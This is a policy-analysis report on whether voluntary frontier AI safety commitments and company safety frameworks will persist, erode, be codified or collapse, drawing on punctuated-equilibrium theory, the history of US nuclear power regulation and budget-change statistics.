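# Will voluntary frontier AI safety commitments last? What punctuated-equilibrium research suggests

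## The commitments and the four ways they could go

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Since July 2023, these companies have governed the safety of their models largely through voluntary commitments. They made some to governments, at the White House and at international summits, and wrote others themselves, as published policies on what they will do when their models become more dangerous. Most of the companies have their headquarters in the United States, where no federal statute requires either kind of commitment, though a few states have begun to legislate.

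Punctuated-equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced, holds that public policy changes little most of the time and occasionally changes a great deal at once. To use it to judge whether voluntary AI safety commitments will last, we need to specify what exactly might last and what would count as evidence either way.

### What the companies promised

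A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company about safety practice that no law requires and no regulator enforces. The best-known set dates from 21 July 2023, when seven companies made eight promises at the White House. White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies would:

- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
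- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy and run;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

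Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. An auditor could check whether a company restricts access to its model weights to staff who need them, but it is hard to see what would count as breaking a promise to prioritise research.

Two clauses in the same text matter for how long the promises might last. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best ones already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they covered nothing then on the market. The companies also intended the promises to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

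The Biden administration first presented the commitments in that light. Its fact sheet of the same day, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), included a pledge to develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". When Apple signed ten months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The new wording suggests a lasting foundation rather than a temporary step, though a press office's word choice is weak evidence. In the meantime,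 the administration had issued the executive order, but Congress had not passed the legislation.

Voluntary commitments can still carry some legal weight. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers adopt a practice, one that skips it may have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. A commitment can therefore have some force after harm has occurred, at least in principle, but it gives no official the power to stop a release beforehand.

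### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models, compared three early frameworks. All three covered the danger that a model might help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or might copy itself or automate AI research, and each set capability thresholds for such dangers. As a model nears a threshold, the company is supposed to tighten the security of the model's weights and add safeguards to the released product.

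The governments of Britain and South Korea made this format a shared commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework. Under the terms in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, assess its models against them before release, and describe the measures that would keep risk below them. The plainest if-then promise in the record is that a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below its thresholds.

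Suppose a company has set its threshold at a model that would give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Its testers find that a new model exceeds that threshold, so the company adds filters and monitoring and tests again. If the remaining risk is below the threshold, the company may go ahead. It has promised to stop if none of its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Later editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* list two kinds of stopping separately. Halting deployment keeps a finished model off the market, while halting development ends work on the model itself.

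The company makes the decision at nearly every step. Governments may give input on thresholds "as appropriate", but the company sets them, and it goes ahead if it judges the residual risk acceptable. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes in public, so a company that loosens its framework and gives its reasons has arguably kept its Seoul commitment.

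### The record in dates

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make the eight White House commitments.
- September 2023: Anthropic issues version 1.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to METR's *Published company policies*.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, make the Seoul commitments, with frameworks due before a summit in France in early 2025, according to UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).
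- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 bring out frameworks around the Paris summit, by Wildeford's account.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign an accord on controls and audits, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: the accord's signatories agree to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

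The December list has SpaceX where the September one has xAI, because SpaceX now owns xAI. Some of the new deadlines are firmer than others. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but they will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

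### Wording, compliance and policy

People who argue about whether the commitments are "holding" are often talking about different things. They may mean the wording of a promise, the company's compliance with that wording, or the public policy of leaving frontier AI safety mainly to the companies, which this report calls the self-governance arrangement. Governments keep choosing this arrangement, whether or not anyone writes it down.

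Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Wording changes most easily. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, and the federal government continued to rely on voluntary commitments throughout.

Companies can fail to keep a commitment even when its wording stays the same. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let their systems be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Some companies also missed the Seoul deadline. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published a framework. Four of them (Inflection, Mistral,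 the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were among the original sixteen. 01.AI and Minimax were not, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations signed later.

Policy could change even if the wording of the commitments and the companies' conduct did not. If Congress required every frontier developer to follow its published framework and let an agency fine those that did not, a company that already followed its framework would not have to change the document or its practices, but it would no longer be governing itself.

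Measuring compliance alone can be misleading. A company about to miss a demanding promise can rewrite it as an easier one and then keep it perfectly, which makes its record look better even though its safeguards are worse. A compliance score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the promise the scorer used.

The arrangement has so far outlasted a change of president, though the reasons for it have shifted. In 2023 the White House called the promises a first step towards binding rules. After the 2026 signing, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick with self-regulation and that the administration had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress is at an impasse. Even so, the promises are still presented as temporary. Duball calls the accord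 a stopgap for a federal law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was "a start".

### Four outcomes and how to recognise them

The commitments could change quickly or slowly, and towards either weaker rules or more binding ones, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Pace | Direction | What an observer would have to see | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
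| Persistence | Little change | None that lasts | Washington still relies on promises; the leading companies still publish frameworks with conditions for halting, and keep them about as well as before | To January 2029 |
| Erosion | Gradual | Weaker | Many small steps at several companies: looser thresholds, vaguer halting conditions, late reports, missed deadlines that cost nothing | A year or more, with few steps the other way |
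| Codification | Gradual or sudden | More binding | Laws or agency rules that cover substantially the same ground as the promises, with an enforcer and penalties | Years if piecemeal, months if by one federal act |
| Collapse | Sudden | Either | Governments or most leading companies abandon the arrangement, leaving nothing in its place or a different kind of regime | Within six months of the first break |

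The periods are conventions. January 2029 is a convenient end point because the current presidential term and the next Congress both end then. Another observer could use a different date, as long as they choose it before seeing the evidence. Otherwise, they could pick a period in which the commitments "held".

Persistence and erosion are the hardest outcomes to tell apart in practice, since frameworks change all the time and some changes make them stricter. A single loosened clause is weaker evidence of erosion than the balance of changes across companies and whether conduct moves the same way. An older Google promise, on military uses of AI, gives an idea of how long erosion can take. In 2018, after staff protests, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reads a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021 as a sign that the company was already returning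 to national security work, and in early 2025 Google removed the promise. If that reading is right, the promise stayed in the text for about four years after Google's practice had changed, and anyone watching only the text would have reported persistence for most of that time.

Wildeford also explains why the steps might all go in one direction. Every company may be better off if all of them are careful, but each gains by moving a little faster than the rest, and each can withdraw from a promise at any time with little immediate consequence. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the commitments are likely to erode unless outside pressure deters backsliding. Public anger or the threat of a law might provide that pressure, but only while people are paying attention.

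Codification and collapse can overlap. If Congress passed a frontier AI law ten weeks after a disaster, self-governance would have ended within months, as in a collapse, but binding law would have replaced promises, as in codification. The classification should depend on what the law contains. If it requires companies to do roughly what their frameworks already describe, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and halting above a threshold, the practices have survived and the outcome is sudden codification. A ban on further development, or a licensing system in which the government approves each model, would be a different regime and therefore a collapse in the binding direction. Collapse could also happen in the other direction, if most of the leading companies drop their frameworks within a few months and the federal government lets them.

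Even widespread non-compliance does not by itself count as collapse. All six signatories could miss the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor, and the arrangement might still continue with new dates and another meeting. The deadlines are therefore a good early test of compliance but a poor test of whether the policy will last.

The outcome can differ between governments and companies. States can codify the commitments while they persist as voluntary at the federal level, and a company's framework can erode under both arrangements. One outcome can also follow another, as when several years of erosion end in a collapse. A forecast therefore has to specify which government and period it covers.

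### Why three quiet years prove little

Punctuated-equilibrium theory predicts that a system will be stable most of the time, with long stretches in which very little happens. Someone living through one of these stretches would find it hard to tell from permanence, so another year in which the commitments survive is not, by itself, evidence against the theory.

Three years of survival is weak evidence that an arrangement is durable, because a fragile one could easily last that long. If an arrangement has a one in ten chance of breaking in any given year, its chance of lasting from July 2023 to December 2026, about 3.4 years, is 0.9 to the power 3.4, or roughly 70 per cent. At a yearly risk of one in five, the chance is still about 47 per cent. Someone who in 2023 thought it equally likely that the arrangement was unbreakable or had the one in ten yearly risk should, after it survived, raise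 the probability that it is unbreakable from 50 to only about 59 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and the yearly risk is surely not constant, because an arrangement is in more danger in a year of alarming incidents than in a year when nobody is thinking about AI, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures.

If the arrangement did break next spring, punctuated-equilibrium theory implies that whatever rules replaced it would most likely go through another long period with little change. A break would therefore not show that AI policy had become permanently volatile.

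## How punctuated-equilibrium theory explains stability and sudden change

A policy that has lasted a few quiet years may be durable or fragile, so a forecast has to rest on what keeps policies stable and what makes them change. Baumgartner and Jones proposed an explanation in a 1991 article, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, and expanded it in a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They took the name "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where some researchers hold that species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. Their political argument starts from the fact that people can pay attention to only a few things at once, and it does not depend on the biology.

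### Why most policies stay still

A person can think hard about only one issue at a time and a legislature about only a few, but governments must deal with thousands. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains that governments cope by leaving most issues to policy subsystems, the small groups of officials, firms and experts who normally decide an issue out of public view. While Congress and the president argue over one or two prominent issues, the subsystems handle the rest at the same time, adjusting each policy a little as circumstances change.

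Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. A monopoly needs both an institution with clear responsibility for the issue and a supportive policy image. A policy image is the way people commonly understand an issue, including both facts and emotional tone. For example, "pesticides end hunger" and "pesticides cause cancer" are two images of pesticides, and a person could find some truth in both. Insiders can protect a monopoly well by appealing to progress or economic growth, or by making the issue seem dull. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how they present an issue as technical or largely solved, so that outsiders lose interest or feel unqualified to join in. Insiders also keep their disagreements private, because a member who takes a grievance outside the group brings in more people and reduces its own influence.

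Negative feedback, meaning any process that counteracts change, then holds the policy in place. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by Baumgartner and Jones, compares it to a thermostat, which turns up the heat when the room cools. If a regulator favours consumers too much, businesses back a rival politician, and consumers do the same if the regulator favours business too much, so decisions stay within a range that both sides can accept.

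Even strong pressure for change runs into friction, the difficulty of deciding and acting that keeps institutions from responding to each new signal. Someone has to notice the problem and learn about it, and then the relevant parties have to agree, which in Washington usually means both chambers of Congress and the president. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, illustrate this with Social Security, the American public pension. In 1940 it covered only 6 per cent of the elderly. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged Congress to expand it, and members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone. Expansion would even have raised money that the wartime government badly needed, since most new contributors would not retire for years. Yet between 1939 and 1950 Congress passed only two very minor adjustments. Then, in August 1950,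 it raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly widened coverage. Real spending on the programme grew by 3 per cent in the 1950 fiscal year, then by 25 and 37 per cent in the next two.

The arguments for expansion had circulated for a decade, so new arguments cannot explain why Congress acted when it did. Friction had kept the policy well short of demand, and when Congress finally acted, it closed much of the gap at once.

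### How errors build up

When a subsystem excludes outsiders, its members also miss what those outsiders know. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that members of a subsystem often have a very incomplete picture of their issue and filter out information that does not fit it. For instance, officials who saw pesticides as a way to grow more food treated the environmental effects as irrelevant.

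In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) use this to explain how mistakes accumulate. Ideally, a decision maker would watch many indicators, weight each by its relevance and reliability, and adjust policy to the combined result. In practice, people focus on one or two. The error is the gap between the policy that all the indicators would imply and the policy implied by the few being watched. It can grow unnoticed for years, until something makes the neglected facts impossible to ignore. They mention the photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Plenty of information about problems at the prison already existed, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until they saw the pictures.

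Jones and Baumgartner write the simplest version of the response as R = bS − C, where R is the resulting change in policy, S is the strength of the signal from the outside world, b is a fraction below one and C is the cost of acting. If b is 0.5 and C is 2, a signal of 4 produces no change and a signal of 10 produces a change of 3. A fixed cost therefore screens out weak signals without distorting the response to strong ones, but they think this is too simple for politics, where the cost depends on whether people obstruct. People may mobilise to block a major change, but they may also join in once it gains support and push for more than the signal warrants. As a result, government does too little for a long time and then, quite possibly, too much.

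### How image and venue change together

A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as a legislature, an agency, a court or a company board. Different venues treat the same issue differently. An energy committee may treat a reactor as a source of electricity, while a court applying an environmental statute treats it as a source of waste heat and radiation.

Suppose reporters begin to describe a technology as dangerous. A health committee that had no reason to look into it now does, and holds hearings. The hearings generate more critical coverage, which makes it easier for a court or a state government to step in. This is positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely. It can happen quickly in the United States because power there is so divided. Opponents can use that division to block a proposal in one place, but it also gives supporters several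 other places to try.

Cause and effect are hard to separate once a feedback loop is running. In the late 1960s, American press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose at about the same time, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to name press coverage, public concern or the hearings as the main cause.

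Venues can shift by accident, but campaigners also seek out friendlier ones, which political scientists call venue shopping. Mississippi's attorney general, for example, took the tobacco issue to court with new legal theories, which others then copied. Baumgartner and Jones credit this with most of the movement towards a national settlement worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Venue shopping is often less calculated than it sounds. The political scientist Sarah Pralle, who studied Canadian forest campaigners in 2003, found that groups also choose venues based on how they see themselves as organisations, and Cairney reports that trial and error plays a large part.

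A wider fight does not always favour the challengers, either. In Virginie Guiraudon's research on European immigration policy, which Baumgartner and colleagues review, migrants' advocates won in national courts, but their opponents weakened those victories by turning to the European Union. AI companies can shop for venues too. A company that dislikes a state's bill can ask Congress to override it.

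After a sudden change, the newcomers usually leave something behind, such as an agency, a statute or a committee with new powers. These remain after the public loses interest, and a new subsystem forms around them.

### The rise and fall of the nuclear subsystem

Baumgartner and Jones built the theory on American civilian nuclear power. They tracked the number of press articles about it and how favourable they were, the number of congressional hearings and how critical they were, and what the regulators did. Their book proposal, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), lists the sources they used across the book's eight issues, including an index of magazine articles, the *New York Times*, congressional records, stock indices and regulatory data. They also collected figures on the underlying problem, which they called "reality checks". These help distinguish a change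 of mood from a change in the facts.

In 1955, Americans reportedly believed that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote the industry and protect the public from its hazards, while also running the weapons programme. A history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, describes these functions as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". *Uranium Triangle* (2022) is named after the three parties that controlled nuclear policy: the electric utilities, the AEC and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Each benefited the others, so all three had reason to keep the arrangement as it was. Once the nuclear power programme was running, public attention fell and experts handled the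 details.

The trouble for nuclear power began among experts. From the late 1960s, some nuclear scientists joined local activists and environmentalists in raising doubts about safety, and public hearings on reactor licences gave them a forum. Utilities were ordering many reactors in what another NRC history calls the "great bandwagon market", so there were plenty of licences to contest. By the 1970s press coverage had grown, and critical articles were beginning to outnumber favourable ones.

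More congressional committees then took up the issue, and their tone grew more negative. Courts applied the new National Environmental Policy Act to licensing decisions the AEC had already made, and state and local governments used planning law to delay construction. The AEC ceased to exist in 1975, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. According to Cairney, as of 2011 nobody had commissioned a new plant since 1977.

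Experts dissented first, then gained a public forum, and press coverage became more negative. Hostile committees and courts followed, and their decisions gave the press more to report. The change in venues therefore helped change the issue's image as well as resulting from it.

Baumgartner and Jones called this "subsystem collapse". In a 1991 article quoted in *Subsystem collapse*, they defined it as a reorganisation that lets interests unsympathetic to the industry "intrude in the policy process in critical ways", and they said it can happen to different degrees. This is a narrower idea than the collapse of self-governance defined in the opening section, because critics could enter the AI subsystem and win only stricter promises.

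Major policy change can come before a disaster. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which most people remember as the turning point, happened in March 1979, four years after the end of the AEC. In Cairney's account, the accident reinforced an image of nuclear power that had already become negative. An observer who waited for an accident before taking the opposition seriously would have missed most of the change.

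The case is less clear as evidence that image and venue caused the change, because construction costs were also rising. Scholars have argued about those costs since at least 1980. Utilities might have stopped ordering expensive reactors even with a friendly regulator. Rising costs can hardly explain the courts' environmental rulings or the abolition of the Joint Committee, but they may explain much of the drop in orders. The theory fits less well outside the United States. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper that applies it to fifty years of British nuclear policy, finds some support for it and some weaknesses.

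In *Nuclear power decision makers speak* (1983), Lichter observed that nuclear hearings had become more numerous and sharper in tone, but cautioned against concluding that decision makers had become as wary of nuclear plants as the public. This favours punctuated-equilibrium theory, because if policy could change that much while insiders kept their opinions, the change must have come from other participants.

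### Why the same event can matter or not

A small example shows how friction and accumulated error combine. Suppose pressure for binding AI rules grows by 1 unit each quarter, but policy changes only when the total reaches 6. Policy stays the same for five quarters, then changes by 6 units in the sixth, and the pressure returns to zero. Without friction, policy would have changed by 1 unit each quarter and reached the same total change by the sixth.

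An alarming incident worth 3 units would change policy at once in quarter 4, when it would bring the total to 4 + 3 = 7. In quarter 1, the same incident would bring the total to only 1 + 3 = 4, and policy would not change.

| Quarter | No incident | Incident in quarter 4 | Incident in quarter 1, pressure lasts | Incident in quarter 1, pressure fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
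| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6, policy changes | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7, policy changes | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 6, policy changes | 2 | 3 | 6, policy changes |

The effect of an incident therefore depends on the stored pressure as well as the incident's size. In quarter 5, an incident of 1 unit would be enough to trigger a change six times as large, and commentators would probably credit the incident with the whole change. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate this with a sandpile. As grains drop steadily onto the pile, most landslides are small and a few are huge, but the grain that sets off a huge one is no bigger than the others.

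As the right-hand columns show, an early incident that seems to achieve nothing may still bring the change forward, here from quarter 6 to quarter 3, if people stay worried. If the extra 3 units fade by 1 each quarter, the change still comes in quarter 6. So whether an ignored warning has an effect depends on how long people remember it, or on whether somebody writes it into a report or a draft bill that remains after the news coverage ends.

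Small concessions have the opposite effect. If the companies and the White House release half a unit of pressure each quarter, by signing accords or tightening a framework, the total reaches 6 only in quarter 12. Some evidence suggests that real governments behave this way. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study by Michael Berkman and Christopher Reenock, who found that American states which reorganise their administrations gradually can avoid the need for sweeping reorganisations later. But this works only if the concession deals with the cause of the pressure. A promise that calms people while the danger keeps growing reduces the visible pressure but leaves the policy error uncorrected.

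The theory is hard to apply because nobody can directly measure the pressure for policy change. Polls, press coverage and hearings are rough substitutes, and the threshold that pressure must cross to produce change presumably shifts with elections and committee chairs.

The example also leaves out imitation. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart distinguish friction, in which pressure builds behind a barrier until it overflows, from cascades, in which actors copy one another. Using data on Belgian parliamentary questions and media coverage in the 1990s, they found that each contributed independently to the bursts. A cascade needs much less built-up pressure. If a large state acted on AI and several others copied it within a few months, policy could change suddenly even if nobody had been especially angry the year before.

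### The case for gradual change

Other scholars doubt that large changes need a sudden break. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe several ways an institution can change greatly while appearing to continue. One is drift, in which a rule stays the same but its effects change because the world around it has changed. Another is layering, in which people add new rules on top of old ones. A third is conversion, in which people use an existing rule for a new purpose.

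Drift, layering and conversion are all easy to imagine for AI. A safety framework would drift if its thresholds stayed the same while models began doing work that the framework's writers had not foreseen. A state that requires companies to publish their frameworks adds a layer of law to a voluntary practice. Conversion could happen in the negligence cases that Wildeford describes, where a promise meant to reassure the public becomes a legal standard for judging the company's conduct.

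Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where defenders of the status quo can block formal change and the rules leave a lot of discretion to those who apply them. These conditions fairly describe the federal position in 2026, with Congress at an impasse and companies judging their own residual risk. On this account, the promises would formally remain in place but gradually come to mean less.

Benjamin Cashore and Michael Howlett raise a different difficulty in *Punctuating Which Equilibrium?* (2007), a study of forestry in the Pacific Northwest. They separate a policy's goals from its detailed settings, such as how much timber a company may cut. The settings can change drastically because the goals have stayed the same, as when a long-standing duty to protect wildlife suddenly requires a halt to logging. They also distinguish small steps that cancel out from small steps that continue in one direction,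 which can change a policy as much as one sudden change does. Measuring only the size of each step would miss this difference.

Drift, in which a policy stays the same while its subject changes, is very nearly what Jones and Baumgartner mean by accumulating error. The two camps disagree about how it ends. Punctuated-equilibrium theory implies that the gap between the policy and its subject eventually becomes impossible to ignore and closes abruptly. Mahoney and Thelen's account allows that it may never close, or that people may close it gradually through layering and reinterpretation, without any single change large enough to make headlines. With AI, there is a reason to expect drift to end abruptly. Models improve so quickly that a gap that took decades to open in pension policy could open in a year or two, and a serious accident would be hard to reinterpret away. This reason is weaker for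 layering, which several states can do quickly.

### Can the theory say anything in advance?

A fair criticism of the theory is that it fits any outcome, because lasting self-governance would count as equilibrium and its breakdown as a punctuation. The theory's founders concede much of this. Baumgartner and colleagues write that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", and that the theory has become vaguer as it has become more general. Across whole systems of policies, they predict many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and not many in between. Other researchers can test this statistical claim, but they cannot use it to predict when a particular policy will change.

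The choice of early cases adds to the problem, because nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco are all issues on which an established monopoly fell apart. A researcher who studies only collapsed monopolies can learn what happened before the collapse, but not how often the same warning signs appeared without one. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the top of the political agenda does not guarantee major change, because opponents often blunt a reform when decisions are made. They also cite Robert Wood's work on federal land management, where even subsystems full of conflict sometimes avoided disruption by managing the conflict.

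The theory still supports a conditional forecast. If the nuclear pattern holds, experts should visibly dissent, coverage should turn critical, and venues with no stake in the industry's success should take up the issue before a break. A federal break in AI policy without any of these signs would count against the theory. Their presence would raise the probability of a break but would not indicate when it would happen.

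### Does a theory of public policy apply to private promises?

Although the theory is about governments and the commitments are made by companies, letting companies govern themselves is a public policy. Firms were also central to the theory's original case, nuclear power. Utilities were one corner of the uranium triangle, and mainly private experts ran the details of nuclear policy once the public stopped paying attention.

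One weakness of this comparison is that the nuclear monopoly had its own statute, agency and congressional committee, while frontier AI has an accord, some deadlines and a president who opposes federal legislation. The AI arrangement therefore looks easier to overturn, since a new president could abandon it without repealing anything. But it also leaves critics without an obvious target like the AEC, which could be abolished. Critics who object to the lack of a law would have to get one passed, and friction is greatest at that stage.

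The text of the promises, by contrast, faces little friction, because a company can revise its framework without the agreement of a rival, a court or a legislature. Low friction should mean frequent, modest changes, and METR's count of nine versions of Anthropic's policy in about three years fits that pattern. Jones and Baumgartner also reason that the more efficiently an institution punishes error, the less erratic its decisions will be. Their example is an executive who ignores the market and sees the company's value fall. But the market punishes commercial errors, and a framework that is too weak may not hurt a company until something goes wrong. The frequent revisions could therefore track competitors closely while barely responding to the danger. The theory does not predict whether revisions will strengthen or weaken a framework, which would take something like Wildeford's prisoner's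 dilemma.

### What each account predicts for self-governance

Punctuated-equilibrium theory therefore predicts that companies will revise their commitments often and in small ways, while federal policy will barely change until it changes a lot. The rival accounts differ from it mainly on federal policy.

| Account | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and accumulated error | Federal persistence, then sudden codification or collapse, out of proportion to whatever set it off | Federal rules that tighten in modest steps, each in line with the latest incident |
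| Cascades | A break that spreads from one venue to several others within months, possibly with little warning | Venues that act repeatedly without anyone copying them |
| Drift, layering and conversion | Erosion behind stable wording, with piecemeal codification in states and courts | An abrupt federal regime that owes nothing to earlier rules or practices |
| Cumulative small steps | Erosion or codification if the revisions keep pointing the same way, persistence if they cancel out | Years of revisions in one direction that leave actual practice where it was |

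None of these accounts settles whether a sudden change would make rules stricter or looser. Friction lets pressure build in either direction, and some of it comes from people who think AI companies already face too many demands. The nuclear industry gained its early privileges through a burst of public enthusiasm, so a sudden change in AI companies' favour would fit the theory as well as a crackdown would.

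The accounts are easiest to tell apart after an alarming incident that seems to change nothing. If the pressure it creates lasts, a less serious incident should be enough to have an effect next time. If the pressure fades, the next incident will have little to add to, and a series of incidents could leave federal policy unchanged. If change is gradual, it would appear instead as small adjustments that few people noticed at the time, in the next version of a company's framework or the details of a state law.

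## What budget and agenda datasets show about the pace of policy change

The theory predicts many tiny policy changes and a few enormous ones. Researchers test this by measuring how much each of a government's policies changes from year to year and comparing the sizes of thousands of changes, because a single case such as nuclear power cannot show how often policies change abruptly.

### The datasets

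Most of the data come from the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of researchers who sort government activity by topic, including bills, laws, hearings, speeches, court rulings and budgets. *Comparative Policy Agendas*, a 2019 book about the project, reports that it covers more than twenty countries, with records for some going back to the Second World War.

Coders give each item one topic from a shared list, so researchers can compare hearings on nuclear energy in 1955 with those in 1975, or Danish laws with American ones. The codebook, *CAP Topics* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025), has 21 major topics, such as energy, and 220 subtopics, such as nuclear energy. Some series are samples. For the *New York Times*, coders took the first entry on every odd-numbered page of the newspaper's index, yielding 56,910 entries for 1946 to 2016, according to the Comparative Agendas Project's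 *Datasets / Codebooks*.

James True created the American budget series that Jones and Koski (2017) describe in *Budget Authority*. It begins with the 1947 fiscal year, corrects for inflation and groups spending by long-term purpose, so that a category means roughly the same thing across decades. It measures budget authority, the permission Congress gives agencies to commit money. Budget data are useful because they show, in dollars, how much the government decided to do about an issue, whereas hearing counts measure how much attention it received.

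The list has no topic for AI, and the nearest subtopic is "Computers", which covers the computer industry, internet regulation and cyber security. A hearing on dangerous models would probably get the same code as one on hacking, while a hearing on AI and jobs might go under labour. These datasets therefore can't be used to trace the history of AI policy, but they can show how policies usually change, which is a starting point for forecasts.

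### Measuring how punctuated a series is

In a bell curve, most values lie fairly near the average and extreme ones are very rare. The distribution of policy changes usually has a higher peak near zero, fewer moderate changes, and many more extreme ones than a bell curve. Statisticians call this distribution fat-tailed.

Kurtosis measures this shape. Variance is the average squared distance of values from their mean, and kurtosis is the average fourth power of those distances divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power makes values far from the mean count much more than those near it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

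Suppose a policy has twenty yearly changes: eighteen zeros, one +3 and one −3. The average change is zero. The squared distances from the average add up to 18, so the variance is 18/20 = 0.9. The fourth powers of those distances add up to 162, so their average is 162/20 = 8.1. The kurtosis is 8.1/0.9² = 10, far above the bell curve's 3.

A series of nineteen zeros and a single jump has a kurtosis of about 18, whatever the size of the jump, because the size cancels out of the calculation. For n values with a single jump, the kurtosis is n²/(n − 1) − 3, so it depends only on the length of the series. With forty values it is about 38. With four it is 2.3, which is below the bell curve's 3 and is the highest kurtosis any four values can have. A yearly series on AI policy since 2023 has at most four values, so its kurtosis would be below 3 however large the policy change in any one year.

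Many researchers prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure that depends less on single extreme values. A bell curve scores about 0.123, and the maximum is 1. L-kurtosis is also unreliable for short series, because by the usual formula any series with one jump and otherwise only zeros scores exactly 1. The four-year AI series would therefore look less punctuated than a bell curve by kurtosis, but as punctuated as possible by L-kurtosis.

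Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, advise using several hundred observations, which is why researchers pool many policy areas and many years. AI commitments have produced far fewer. Anthropic's nine versions of its safety framework give eight changes. Twenty companies with eight changes each would give 160, and someone would first have to judge the size of each change.

### What budgets show

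*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) provides the broadest evidence. It analyses the national budgets of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, as well as spending by American states and Danish local governments. Budget changes were fat-tailed in all of them, though the strength of the pattern varied with political institutions. The pattern held even in parliamentary systems, where governments usually control their legislatures and might have been expected to adjust budgets more smoothly than the American government, with its divided powers.

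In most of the systems, budget increases were more punctuated than cuts. Governments seem to enter new areas faster than they leave old ones, perhaps because an established programme has staff, long-term commitments and people who depend on it. If new regulation behaves like new spending, a federal AI regime would arrive more abruptly than it would later weaken. The finding is less useful for judging how fast the present voluntary commitments could weaken, because they have no agency or budget to slow their removal.

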